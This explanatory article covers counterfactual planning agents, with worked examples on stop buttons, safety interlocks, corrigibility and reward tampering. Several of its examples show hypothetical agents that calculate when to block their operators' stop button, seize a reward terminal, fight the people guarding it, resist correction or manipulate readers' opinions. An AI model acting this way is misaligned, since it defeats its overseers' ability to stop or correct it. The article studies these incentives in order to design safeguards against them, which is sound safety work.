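# Expected-utility agents that plan in a model other than the world they act in

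## What does it mean to plan in one model and act in another world?

For each option, an expected-utility agent multiplies the worth of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the option with the highest total. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. To make this calculation, it needs a model, meaning a description of the world, usually much simplified, that gives the results of each option and their probabilities. The agent plans in this model but acts in the world itself. Textbook problems usually assume that the two match. When they differ, the agent may choose an option that is best in the model but not in the world.

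The agent compares its options in a model, called the *planning model*, but its chosen action takes effect in a different environment, called the *actual world*.

### Expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers a result. The expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $U(o)$ is the utility of an outcome, and $P_A(o)$ is its probability on the supposition that the agent does $A$. The entry on expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker who may take an umbrella or leave it at home. Taking it has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it has utility 0 in rain and 10 in the dry. If the probability of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker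 takes it.

But suppose the 0.6 came from yesterday's forecast and the chance of rain today is really 0.4. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 6, while taking it is worth 5. The walker takes it anyway, having done the arithmetic correctly with the wrong probability.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In a second version of the encyclopedia's example, the walker assigns 4 to being dry and encumbered, 2 to being wet and 8 to being dry and free. The order of preference and the 0.6 chance of rain are the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the theory's rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls it the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends, but describes problems it has with infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities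 and aversion to risk.

### Policies, rewards and two kinds of value

The walker decides once, but most agents act many times, and what they do later depends on what happens in between. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent can be in. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) proposed treating the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth in hand that may be bad. When the cook chooses to break the sixth egg into the bowl, his choice includes having toast if that egg spoils the others.

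An agent that acts over many rounds usually receives its utility in instalments, which machine learning researchers call *rewards*. A discount factor $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 after one round and 8.1 after two. Such a factor also keeps the total finite for an agent that runs for ever. At 0.9, a reward of 10 every round adds up to 100.

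A *world model* gives the probability of each next situation, given the present situation and the action taken. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a model as something that mimics the behaviour of certain aspects of the environment, so a model need not copy everything.

Every policy $\pi$ then has two values. Write $M$ for the planning model, $W$ for the actual world and $r_t$ for the reward in round $t$:

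$$V_M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_M\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;\pi\Big],\qquad V_W(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_W\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;\pi\Big].$$

Each policy has a *model value* $V_M$, the expected discounted total reward under the planning model's probabilities, and a *world value* $V_W$, the same expectation under the actual world's probabilities. The agent picks the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest $V_M$, but the reward it gets on average is $V_W(\pi^*)$. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) defines the same two values for agents that learn their models from data, where the model's rewards may be wrong as well as its probabilities.

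A false model does harm only when it changes which policy ranks highest, and the size of the model's error is a poor guide to whether that happens. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a two-step task in which the learned model makes one action look slightly better than another when it is actually worse by the same small margin, so an agent that plans with the model chooses wrongly. In a companion case, the model assigns probability 1 to a transition whose true probability is 0, the largest error possible, but still gives every policy exactly its true value because nothing the agent cares about depends on that transition.

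The notion of world value assumes that the actual world has probabilities of its own, against which one can check the agent's. Savage's theory does not assume this. His probabilities are personal degrees of belief, and his axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that the formal theory does not address how accurate those beliefs are. Assuming that the world has its own probabilities is a modest addition to Savage's theory when the probability is something like the frequency with which a machine's operators press a button, and a much larger one when the event is unique.

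### Observing a variable and setting it by hand

Probabilities alone do not always determine what an action would do. Predicting its effects can also require knowing what causes what. This is usually shown in a causal graph, where arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), which studies safety mechanisms for hypothetical machines as capable as people in general problem solving, introduces these graphs with a dice game. A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers, so the graph has an arrow from each die to the score.

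Suppose an onlooker sees a score of 12. Both dice must show six, so the probability that the green die shows six rises from 1/6 to 1. Now suppose someone instead writes 12 on the score sheet without looking at the dice. The probability that the green die shows six stays at 1/6. Setting a variable in this way is an *intervention*. It cuts the variable off from its usual causes, so the variable's value gives no information about them, and it affects only variables further along the arrows.

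One can also alter a graph to describe a game that nobody is playing. Holtman draws a second graph in which the red die has a six on every face, which raises the average score from 7 to 9.5. The new graph is false of the dice on the table, but it is still a definite model, and one could use it to plan a bet.

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision as a causal graph with square nodes added for the agent's choices and diamond nodes for utility. The best policy is the rule for making those choices that gives the highest expected total utility.

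Decision theorists disagree about whether $P_A(o)$ in the expected-utility formula should treat the agent's act as an observation or as an intervention. The dispute doesn't matter when the act is evidence only about its effects, as in the next example.

### A stop button in three rounds

An agent can make 10 units in each of three rounds. In round 1 it can either work or spend the round blocking its operators' stop button. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 0.6 probability that the operators press it after round 1, which would end production. There is no discounting.

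Take first an agent whose planning model is true. If it works in round 1, it makes 10 units for certain and a further 20 with probability 0.4:

$$10 + 0.4\times 20 = 18.$$

If the agent blocks the button, it makes nothing in round 1 and 20 units afterwards. Since 20 is more than 18, it blocks the button. The calculation counts only units, not any dislike of being stopped.

Now the planning model changes in one way. The operators still press the button as often as before, but pressing it has no effect, so the causal graph no longer has an arrow from the button to production. In this model, working is worth 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Blocking is still worth 20, because the agent loses a round's work and gets nothing in return. The agent therefore works. In the actual world the button does stop production, and the agent makes 18 units on average.

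| Policy | Model value, true model | Model value, pressing has no effect | World value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in round 1 | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| Block in round 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the table, the agent with the false model expects 30 units but receives 18, 12 fewer. The most it could have received was 20, so it loses only 2 units by planning with the false model.

The true-model agent also has reason to block only under narrow conditions. If the operators press with probability $p$, working is worth $30-20p$, and blocking is better only when $p$ exceeds one half. Discounting raises this threshold, because blocking gives up units now for units later. At $p = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, blocking is still better, by 17.1 to 16.84. At the same $p$ but with a discount factor below about 0.88, the agent leaves the button alone, even though its model is true and no one has tampered with it. In the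 model where pressing has no effect, working is worth more at every $p$ and every $\gamma$.

### Error, limits and design

An agent's planning model can differ from the actual world because the agent has made a mistake, because the agent is too small to hold a true model, or because a designer made them differ on purpose.

The agent's model can be wrong because the agent has to estimate it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent plans with its current estimate, acts, observes what the environment does, revises the estimate and plans again. Suppose the agent with the stop button goes through many runs, starting with an estimate of 0.3 for the chance of a press. It expects working to be worth 24, so it works. The operators keep pressing the button six times in ten, so the agent's estimate rises past one half and it starts to block the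 button. The more accurate estimate leads to the behaviour that the operators would least like to see.

The opposite mistake can last much longer. If the operators press the button one time in ten but the agent's estimate is 0.6, it blocks the button and gets 20 units when working is worth 28. Nobody can press a blocked button, so the agent never collects the observations that would correct its estimate. Many learning systems occasionally act at random for this sort of reason. Even so, Holtman holds that perfect learning, in which the learned model exactly matches the environment, is generally impossible outside toy worlds.

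Agents plan in imperfect models partly because of the world's size. An agent is one part of the world it has to model, and *World model*, a reference page on agent foundations, concludes that it could not typically hold a perfect representation of the whole. Savage had met the same obstacle in his theory of rational choice, which describes an idealised person. Gaifman and Liu (2018) observe in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* that one should grant this person unlimited powers of deduction and computation. Such a person could survey every possible history of the universe, which Savage called the *grand world*, and choose one policy for life. Savage thought the idea "utterly ridiculous" for anybody else. People cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way, so they decide in *small worlds*, which leave out most distinctions.

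Savage ridicules only the demand that one choose a policy for a whole life in advance. Binmore reads the ridicule more broadly, as a ban on using the theory outside small worlds, and accuses later Bayesians of forgetting the ban. Savage did think that people can apply his theory only by confining their attention to a small world, and he admitted that he could give no general rule for choosing one.

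A small world in Savage's sense is a less detailed but still accurate description of a larger one. "The brown egg is rotten" completely describes a state of a world that contains only that egg. In a world that contains the whole dozen, it covers 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven.

Lumping can still distort. Savage's example of a small-world decision is a man named Jones who is thinking of buying a convertible. In the small world the car is a prize with a fixed worth. In the grand world its worth depends on holidays, illness and inflation, so that what looks like a sure result is really another gamble. Savage showed that a small world can obey all his axioms and yet yield the wrong probabilities, and he called a small world that is only guaranteed to pass the first test a *pseudo-microcosm*. If $h$ is the better of two prizes and $g$ the worse,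 the small-world probability of an event $B$ is

$$Q(B)=P(B)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[h-g\mid B]}{\mathbb{E}[h-g]},$$

where $P$ is the grand-world probability. Events in which the prize matters more get extra weight.

Suppose a sunny summer and a wet one are equally likely, and a convertible is worth 3 to Jones in a sunny summer and 1 in a wet one. A ticket that pays a convertible if the summer is sunny is then worth 1.5 to him, and one that pays if it is wet is worth 0.5. If he treats the car as a prize of fixed worth, his preferences fit a probability of 0.75 for sun. That figure ranks his tickets for convertibles correctly but will mislead him when the prize is cash. Paying 6 for a chance to win 10 if the summer is sunny looks good at 0.75 but is a bad bet at 0.5, the true probability. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but he had no practical test for the problem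 and advised caution.

Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, objected that people do not derive their small worlds from a grand world that they can see. They list the considerations they are aware of and suspect that they have missed some. In his theory, a person may therefore value a sure prize differently from an act that seems to deliver the same prize in every state, and the difference is smaller the more the person trusts the model. This seems closer to the position of any real agent, which cannot compare its model with the full world to measure what is missing.

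A designer can also deliberately make the planning model differ from the actual world. In what Holtman calls counterfactual planning, the agent carries out in the world whatever action does best in such a model. Savage's decision-maker leaves things out because of limited capacity and would benefit from a fuller model. Holtman's agent may have learned a great deal about its surroundings, including how often people press the button, but its planning model will still contain no consequence of the press. More data would correct an underestimate of 0.3 but would not restore an arrow that the designer left out on purpose, so this agent keeps working in round 1, and being stopped six times in ten, for as long as it runs.

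## How does a counterfactual planner choose its actions?

Holtman separates what an agent learns from the model it plans in. He draws one diagram for each and connects them with a one-line definition of the agent.

### The learning world

The first diagram, which Holtman calls the *learning world*, shows the agent acting in its environment and recording what happens. At time step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$ and the agent takes action $a_t$. The function $S(s',s,a)$ gives the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent has no direct access to $S$, which describes the actual world's dynamics.

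The agent does have an *observational record*, a list of what it has seen so far. After each step it adds an entry containing the new state, the previous state and the action it took in between:

$$o_t = o_{t-1} + (s_t,\,s_{t-1},\,a_{t-1}),$$

where the plus sign means adding an entry to the end of the list. The list may start empty, or it may start with a long history from earlier training, in the same environment or in a simulator.

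A learning system $\mathcal{L}$ turns the record into a *prediction function* $L=\mathcal{L}(o)$. $L$ has the same form as $S$, and $L(s',s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the probability $S(s',s,a)$. Holtman doesn't specify how $\mathcal{L}$ works, so it could be a present-day neural network or something far more capable.

The learning world's arrows show how the agent's actions change the environment and how the record influences later actions. It has no utility nodes, and the agent's goals appear only in the second diagram.

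### The planning model and the agent definition

The second diagram is the planning model, which Holtman calls the *planning world*. It is a causal influence diagram, and the agent builds it from three ingredients. The present state $s$ of the environment is the starting point. $L$ takes the place of the unknown $S$ and predicts what follows each action. A reward function $R$, supplied by the designer, scores each change of state. The policy with the highest model value is written $\pi^*_p$, where $p$ stands for the planning model. The agent definition then connects the two diagrams:

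$$\pi(o,s)=\pi^*_p(s),\qquad\text{where } L=\mathcal{L}(o).$$

The agent fits $L$ to its record, builds the planning model, and finds the best policy in that model. It then checks which action that policy takes in the present state and takes that action in the actual world.

If the planning model is as accurate as the agent's learning allows, the agent is a *factual planner*. A *counterfactual planner* can have the same learning world and the same $L$, but its designer has changed the planning diagram so that it gives a false picture of the future. The agent in the stop-button example became a counterfactual planner when its designer removed the arrow from the button to production in its planning model.

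Real agents fall short of this definition in two ways. Finding the exact best policy usually takes too much computation, so they use one that does reasonably well in the planning model. Their sensors also seldom reveal the whole state, so the planning model must start from a probability distribution over possible states. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent that keeps separate estimates of many quantities, such as the position of a gripper's tip. The error bar on an estimate may widen when no sensor is measuring that quantity.

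The agent builds a new planning model at every step, with a new starting state, a longer record, and often a different $L$. A plan may cover the whole future, but the agent is sure to carry out only its first action. An agent that had planned to go on working could therefore later block its stop button, once it had learned how often its operators press the button.

### Learning well and pursuing reward well

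Holtman calls a learning system *perfect* if, from some time $t_p$ onwards, it is certain to produce the true dynamics:

$$P\big(\mathcal{L}(O_t)=S\big)=1\quad\text{for all } t\ge t_p.$$

$O_t$ is the record at time $t$, written as a random variable because it depends on what happens to the agent. He thinks perfect learning is generally impossible outside toy worlds, so he also defines a *reasonable* learning system, for which $L\approx S$ replaces $L=S$. The sign $\approx$ means "close enough for the application". For example, a designer might require $L$ to reach a certain score on a test that compares it with $S$.

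Neither definition involves reward. Researchers more often judge an agent's learning by how close the agent comes to the highest utility it could get. By that standard, the agent that leaves its stop button alone seems to have learned badly, because it gets less utility than it could. But its $L$ may equal $S$, in which case the loss comes from how the designer used $L$. Holtman suggests that the usual standard makes this kind of design easy to overlook, and that this is partly why stop buttons look so hard to build in other frameworks.

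However, the separation is incomplete. Someone has to decide which errors are small enough to ignore, and even a tiny error in $L$ can reverse the ranking of two policies. For agents with limited sensors, Holtman compares predicted sensor readings with real ones. He allows the designer to check only the readings that the reward function will use, in which case the reward function helps determine what the agent has to predict well.

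A second difficulty is that the record covers only actions the agent has taken. Suppose the agent with the stop button has always worked in round 1. A lookup table that returns the recorded next states, whatever the action, fits the record perfectly, but it falsely predicts that an agent that spends round 1 blocking the button will make 10 units in that round. Holtman therefore requires $L$ to be close to $S$ for every combination of state and action, including those missing from the record. To help meet this standard, a learning system can prefer simpler functions to lookup tables, and the agent can occasionally act at random so that the record covers more actions.

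*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) provides some experimental support for this requirement. Its training method, which helps a model separate the futures that different actions would lead to, raised planning success on three benchmarks by up to 11.6 points. Across several classes of model trained from scratch, the degree to which a model separated these futures had a correlation of at least 0.94 with planning success, although the paper treats this as an initial calibration. The paper uses "counterfactual" to describe accurate predictions about actions the agent did not take, whereas Holtman's counterfactual planning model is deliberately false. Holtman's agent needs these accurate predictions too, because the designer means to falsify only one chosen feature of the model and relies on $L$ for the rest.

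### A planner with a short horizon

Holtman's simplest counterfactual planner plans only $N$ steps ahead, although it will go on acting forever. It has the same learning world as the factual planner, but its planning diagram stops after $N$ steps, so nothing later affects the value of a policy.

Suppose an agent can buy a machine that costs 5 in the first step and returns 2 in each later step. The machine never wears out, the offer stays open, the agent can buy only one, and there is no discounting within the horizon. Declining is worth 0. An agent that plans three steps ahead values buying now at

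$$-5+2+2=-1$$

and declines. An agent that plans five steps ahead gets $-5+2+2+2+2=+3$ and buys. It does not put off the purchase, because buying one step later would leave only three returns within its horizon and be worth 1. In general, buying now is worth $2N-7$, so an agent needs a horizon of at least four steps to buy.

The three-step planner declines again at every later step, because each new planning model also covers only three steps. After 100 steps it has 0, while an agent that bought the machine at the start has 193. Further observation will not lead the planner to buy, even if its $L$ correctly predicts that a working machine returns 2 at every step, because its planning model leaves out everything after the third step.

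Holtman gives three safety reasons for building such an agent. The agent will not invest in new capabilities that would benefit it only after $N$ steps, which makes its behaviour easier for people to oversee. Mistakes in the reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect on what it does. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its failure to plan ahead. The drawback of the second benefit is that the agent also ignores correct penalties for damage that appears after $N$ steps.

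A designer may also shorten the horizon just to save computation. In his 2020 paper, Holtman has the agent look a finite number of steps ahead so that it can finish its calculation in finite time and space. An agent whose horizon is short for this reason could run the same program as one whose designer wanted a short horizon regardless of computing limits. A faster computer would be a reason to lengthen the horizon only if it had been shortened to save computation.

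### Plans that the agent never carries out

The three-step planner in the machine example plans to do nothing and does nothing. Other agents with short horizons keep planning to act but never do. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows as it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. Because the next step always offers more, it waits forever and receives nothing.

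A factual planner with a constant discount factor avoids this. With $\gamma=0.9$, the reward is worth 0.5 if the agent takes it at once, 0.6 after one step, 0.6075 after two and about 0.58 after three. The agent plans to wait two steps, does so, and then takes the reward of 3/4. If a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is, a constant discount factor is the only rule that guarantees consistent plans in every environment. Lattimore and Hutter credit this result to Strotz and extend it to agents whose discounting changes with age. A fixed retirement date also gives consistent plans, because every planning model then ends on the same date.

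The agent that waits forever is wrong about its own behaviour as well as the future of its environment. In its planning model, it collects the reward at the next step, but in reality it never does. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes such inconsistency to the agent wrongly anticipating its own actions.

In Holtman's construction, the agent does not learn from the delays even after the thousandth, though its record contains them all, because $L$ predicts only how the environment responds to actions. The agent's later actions in the planning model come from the search for the best policy there. Holtman points out that a second learning system could use the record to predict the agent's own behaviour, but he never puts such predictions into a planning model.

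The problem seems to be uncommon in practice. Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter think it seldom affects them because few games have rewards that grow in this way. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports endless delay in a simulated agent with hyperbolic discounting, which reduces the weight of rewards steeply at first and more slowly later. At every step, the agent took a small immediate reward and planned to switch later to a better long-term option. This happened at only one of the discount settings tested.

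### Why Holtman uses two diagrams

Earlier work used a single diagram for the whole agent. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew such diagrams for many proposed ways of building safe AI systems. When the agent does not know the dynamics of its environment, they add a node for the unknown part, and arrows from past states and rewards to the agent's decisions show what the agent can learn from. They describe the result as a model of an agent that "knows" the framework it is facing. An agent that has learned one thing about its world but plans as if another were true is hard to represent in such a diagram.

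In his 2020 paper, Holtman described an agent whose operators could replace its reward function. He added a term to the agent's rewards to remove most of its incentive to interfere with the operators. In simulations, the agent behaved quite differently from a baseline agent without that term, but the best single diagram he could draw fitted both equally well. The difference was in a formula inside the reward nodes, which didn't affect the arrows. In the later two-diagram notation, the corresponding agents have planning diagrams with different arrows.

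A single diagram can show both the actual world and an imaginary one. Everitt and colleagues drew such a diagram for a question-answering system that gets its reward in an imaginary world where nobody reads its answers. The diagram shows where the reward comes from, but not the observational record, the prediction function that the agent learns from it, or how the agent uses that function to build a new planning model at each step. Holtman argues for two diagrams mainly because they make this role of the learning system visible.

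### A specification for builders

A diagram can be a theory of how something behaves or a specification of how it should behave. Holtman explains the difference with his dice game. Suppose a player throws two ones and writes down a score of 12. If the diagram is a theory of the game, this result refutes it, whereas under a specification the player has made a mistake.

Holtman means his agent definitions as specifications. A definition that leaves the true dynamics $S$ and the starting state open specifies which action the agent's computer must output for any record and state, in whatever environment builders place the agent. Filling in all the parts turns the definition into a runnable simulator.

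A real computer can lose power or suffer damage, but the policy in the diagram cannot. This is an objection to the diagram as a theory of a physical machine. If the diagram is a specification, the builders have to make the machine match it, which includes protecting the computer from the agent's own actions. In 2020 Holtman called the computer in the model a "Platonic entity", a mathematical object outside the part of the world that changes. He wrote that engineers can bring a model and a physical machine closer together by making the model more realistic, for example by giving the agent limited memory, or by building the machine so that it stays close to the model. Bridge designers do the latter when they keep the calculated force on each steel beam below a third of what the steel can bear.

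*The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* argues that any definite claim that a system is safe or stable is a claim about a model of it. Holtman's safety arguments likewise apply to the agent he specifies, and to a physical machine only so far as it follows the specification. The designer of a counterfactual planner wants its planning model to differ from the actual world in a chosen respect, but any difference between the specified agent and the machine that runs it is a fault.

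## Which changes to the planning model remove a reason to act?

A counterfactual planner ignores whatever its planning model leaves out, so a designer can remove a reason to act by leaving out something the reason depends on. In the stop-button example, deleting the arrow from the button to production was enough. Holtman makes similar deletions in his safety designs and gives a graphical rule for finding the arrows to delete.

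### An agent with three interlocks

An *interlock* is a mechanism that stops a machine when certain conditions hold. Holtman's safety-interlock agent has three of them. The agent is always in one of two modes, *go* or *stop*. In go mode it takes the action that does best in its planning model. In stop mode it does nothing, and it never returns to go mode. It switches to stop mode if

$$\text{someone has pressed the button,}\quad\text{or}\quad t>T_{max},\quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal{U}_p>U_{max}.$$

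The time limit $T_{max}$ covers the case where the people overseeing the agent can no longer press any button. $\mathcal{U}_p$ is the model value of the agent's best policy. Holtman treats it as a measure of power, because an agent with a high $\mathcal{U}_p$ expects to achieve a great deal, whether through intelligence, money or other resources. The limit $U_{max}$ guards against the agent's power growing too suddenly for people to react.

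The planning model contains none of these interlocks. It includes the button as part of the environment, and the agent may correctly predict that someone will press it. But the model has no stop mode, so in the model the agent keeps acting after the press, after the time limit and at any level of power. Holtman uses the factual planner's diagram unchanged for the planning model. The diagram becomes false because the actual world now has interlocks that the diagram lacks.

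Suppose the agent from the three-round example has a power limit of 50 and a normal model value of 30. If it discovers how to make 100 units a round, its model value jumps to 300 and it stops before making any. It has no reason to avoid or hide the discovery, because going over the limit carries no penalty in its planning model. The designer has to account for the false model when choosing the limit. This agent makes only 18 units on average, but a limit of 25 would stop it at once, because the interlock checks the 30 units the agent expects to make.

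A designer could instead keep the effects of the button press in the model and reward the agent for shutting down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied this option in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an agent that shuts down when its programmers press the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. They proved that a shutdown reward can give the agent an incentive to prevent the press if the reward is too low, or to cause it if the reward is too high. In the second case, the agent might do something harmful enough to alarm the programmers into pressing the button.

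Their result is easy to check on the three-round agent. Let $c$ be the agent's total utility if the operators press the button and it shuts down. In the original example $c$ is 10, for the units it made before the press. Working is now worth

$$0.4\times 30+0.6\,c,$$

and blocking is still worth 20, so the agent blocks the button whenever $c$ is below about 13.3. If the agent can also make sure that the operators press, doing so is worth $c$, which is more than working is worth once $c$ exceeds 30. Between 13.3 and 30 it leaves the button alone. The safe range depends on the circumstances, however. If the operators press nine times in ten, the range starts at 18.9, and if blocking costs nothing, only 30 itself will do. In their simplest case, Soares and colleagues choose this value, the most the agent could get if nobody pressed. Compensating payments are a way of keeping the two sides equal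 as circumstances change. Holtman's agent needs no such balance, because in its planning model a press doesn't affect utility at all.

Soares and colleagues also considered penalising the agent for resisting. They objected that a penalised agent still has a reason to search for forms of resistance the penalty does not cover, and that a designer should aim for an agent with no such reason. The interlock agent comes close to this aim with respect to its own stopping. It falls short of another of their aims, that an agent should repair a broken stop button or at least report it, because it gains nothing by either blocking the button or repairing it.

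### Changing the reward function through a terminal

People are unlikely to write a good reward function for a powerful agent on the first attempt. Holtman imagines owners who want to make people happy and start with a function that counts smiling humans. When the agent finds out that drugs make people smile, the owners want to replace the function with one that doesn't count smiles caused by drugs. He therefore gives the agent an input terminal, from which it reads its current reward function.

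Write $i_t$ for the function in the terminal at step $t$ and $x_t$ for the state of everything else. The reward at that step is $i_t(x_t,x_{t+1})$. The factual version of the agent plans in a model where the terminal works just as it does in the actual world. Suppose the terminal holds a function that counts new paperclips, and the agent has two possible actions. It can make 10 paperclips, or it can type in a new function that returns $10^{10000}$ whatever happens. Over the next two steps, making paperclips is worth at most

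$$10+10\gamma,$$

and typing in the new function is worth

$$0+\gamma\,10^{10000}.$$

The agent seizes the terminal. If people guard it and the agent has only a 1 per cent chance of beating them, the expected prize is still $10^{9998}$ before discounting, so the agent starts a fight.

The counterfactual version acts in the same actual world, but its planning model computes all future rewards with $i_0$, the function currently in the terminal. In the planning model, the agent can still type into the terminal and change the signal, but this doesn't affect any reward. Both actions lead to the same expected reward $r$ at the next step. Making paperclips is therefore worth $10+\gamma r$ and typing is worth $\gamma r$, so the agent makes paperclips.

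People can still correct this agent because it rereads the terminal each time it builds a new planning model. If its owners replace the paperclip function with one for staples at step 50, the agent plans for staples from then on. At step 49, it still plans as if the paperclip function will stay in place forever. Because of this mistake, it has no reason to prevent the change or bring it about.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

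Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a closely related method, which they call current-reward-function optimisation. They trace it to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Let $\Theta_t$ be the settings of the reward function at step $t$. An ordinary agent planning at step $k$ maximises the expected value of the left-hand sum below, and an agent of the new type maximises that of the right-hand sum:

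$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The change removes the agent's reason to type in a huge reward, since it now judges that future by its present function. But the agent may still resist correction. If it correctly predicts that its later actions will serve whatever function is then in force, it has a reason to keep the present one in place. To remove this reason too, the designer has to give the agent a false model of its own later behaviour, in which it always pursues the present function.

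Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that uses the current function but foresees that a correction would change its behaviour keeps away from the user and collects rocks. An agent that uses the current function and ignores the coming change doesn't touch the tiles, passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds. Holtman's counterfactual terminal agent behaves the same way.

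This result assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the environment. If other people or machines can read the function and will cooperate only when they like it, the agent has a reason to change it. The result also assumes that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on later settings of the function. Another weakness is that an agent that ignores changes to its function won't protect the function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues think the choice depends on whether such protection is more important than letting people make changes.

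Some learning methods may already ignore later changes to the reward function, while others account for them. *Q-learning* may naturally ignore them because it values each action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards. Some versions of *SARSA*, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

### Indifference and paths to value

The interlock agent and the counterfactual terminal agent have a property in common that Holtman calls *indifference*. Take a planning diagram $p$ and a node $X$ in it. Make a copy $q$ in which some other function $D$ determines $X$. The agent is indifferent to $X$ if and only if

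$$\mathcal{U}_p=\mathcal{U}_q\quad\text{for every } D.$$

In the three-round example, let $X$ be the operators' press. In the false model, where pressing has no effect, the best policy is worth 30 whether the operators never press, always press or press six times in ten. In the true model, it is worth 30 if they never press and 20 if they always do. The agent is therefore indifferent to the press only in the false model.

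We can't try every possible $D$, but we can use the graph to find some nodes to which the agent is indifferent. A node is on a *path to value* if a chain of arrows runs from a decision, through that node, to a utility node. The agent is indifferent to any node that is downstream of a decision but not on a path to value.

We can see why by treating the diagram as a simulator that fills in the nodes one at a time, following the arrows. It computes each reward only from nodes that have a chain of arrows leading to that reward. If no chain leads from $X$ to a reward, the simulator could set $X$ to any value without changing any reward or any policy's expected utility, so the agent gains nothing by controlling $X$.

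In the true model of the three-round agent, a path runs from the decision to block, through the press, to production and then to utility. Deleting the arrow from the press to production breaks this path. In the terminal example, a path runs from typing, through the later signal, to the later reward. Holtman breaks this path by making the arrows into later rewards start from the present signal. He also deletes the arrows from later signals to later actions.

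The condition that the node lies downstream of a decision is necessary. The walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella can't affect the weather, so no path from that decision to value runs through the weather. But the walker isn't indifferent to the weather in Holtman's sense, since a drier climate would make it better to leave the umbrella at home.

If no path runs from the decision through $X$ to utility, the agent has no incentive to use $X$. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive, though, because the function at the end of an arrow may ignore that input. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that no rule based on the arrows alone could do better for an agent that makes one decision. Whenever such a path exists, some choice of functions and probabilities gives the agent an incentive to use $X$. Deciding whether a particular agent has that incentive therefore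 requires its functions and probabilities as well as the diagram.

Holtman turns the rule into a procedure. The designer draws a planning model that matches the actual world, finds all the paths to value through the variable in question, and deletes or redirects arrows until no such path is left. This always succeeds, because the designer can, as a last resort, delete the utility nodes, but the resulting agent is indifferent to everything and therefore useless. The hard part is finding changes that remove the unwanted reason to act but leave the agent enough other reasons to do its job.

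### Influence without an incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues use a different test to find out whether an agent has a reason to influence a variable. They imagine that the agent could choose a decision $d$ purely for its effect on $X$, while everything else followed from the decision it really makes. If this would change its expected utility under every best policy, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$. In symbols, for some $d$ and every best policy $\pi^*$,

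$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}_D]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathrm{pa}_D].$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the agent knows when it decides, and $U_{X_d}$ is its utility if $X$ takes the value that $d$ would have given it.

A news feed makes the definition easier to follow. The feed offers a reader five links, one after another, and the reader leaves as soon as a link fails to appeal. A cat link has a 50 per cent chance of a click and a panda link has 40 per cent. But anyone who opens one panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click every panda link after it. Five cat links bring

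$$0.5+0.5^2+0.5^3+0.5^4+0.5^5\approx 0.97$$

clicks on average, and five panda links bring $5\times 0.4=2$. A system that maximises clicks shows pandas.

If the reader sees the panda links but has the opinions they would have had after seeing only cats, the chance of a click stays at 40 per cent for every link, and the average falls from 2 to about 0.66. Because the average changes, the system has an incentive to influence the reader's opinions.

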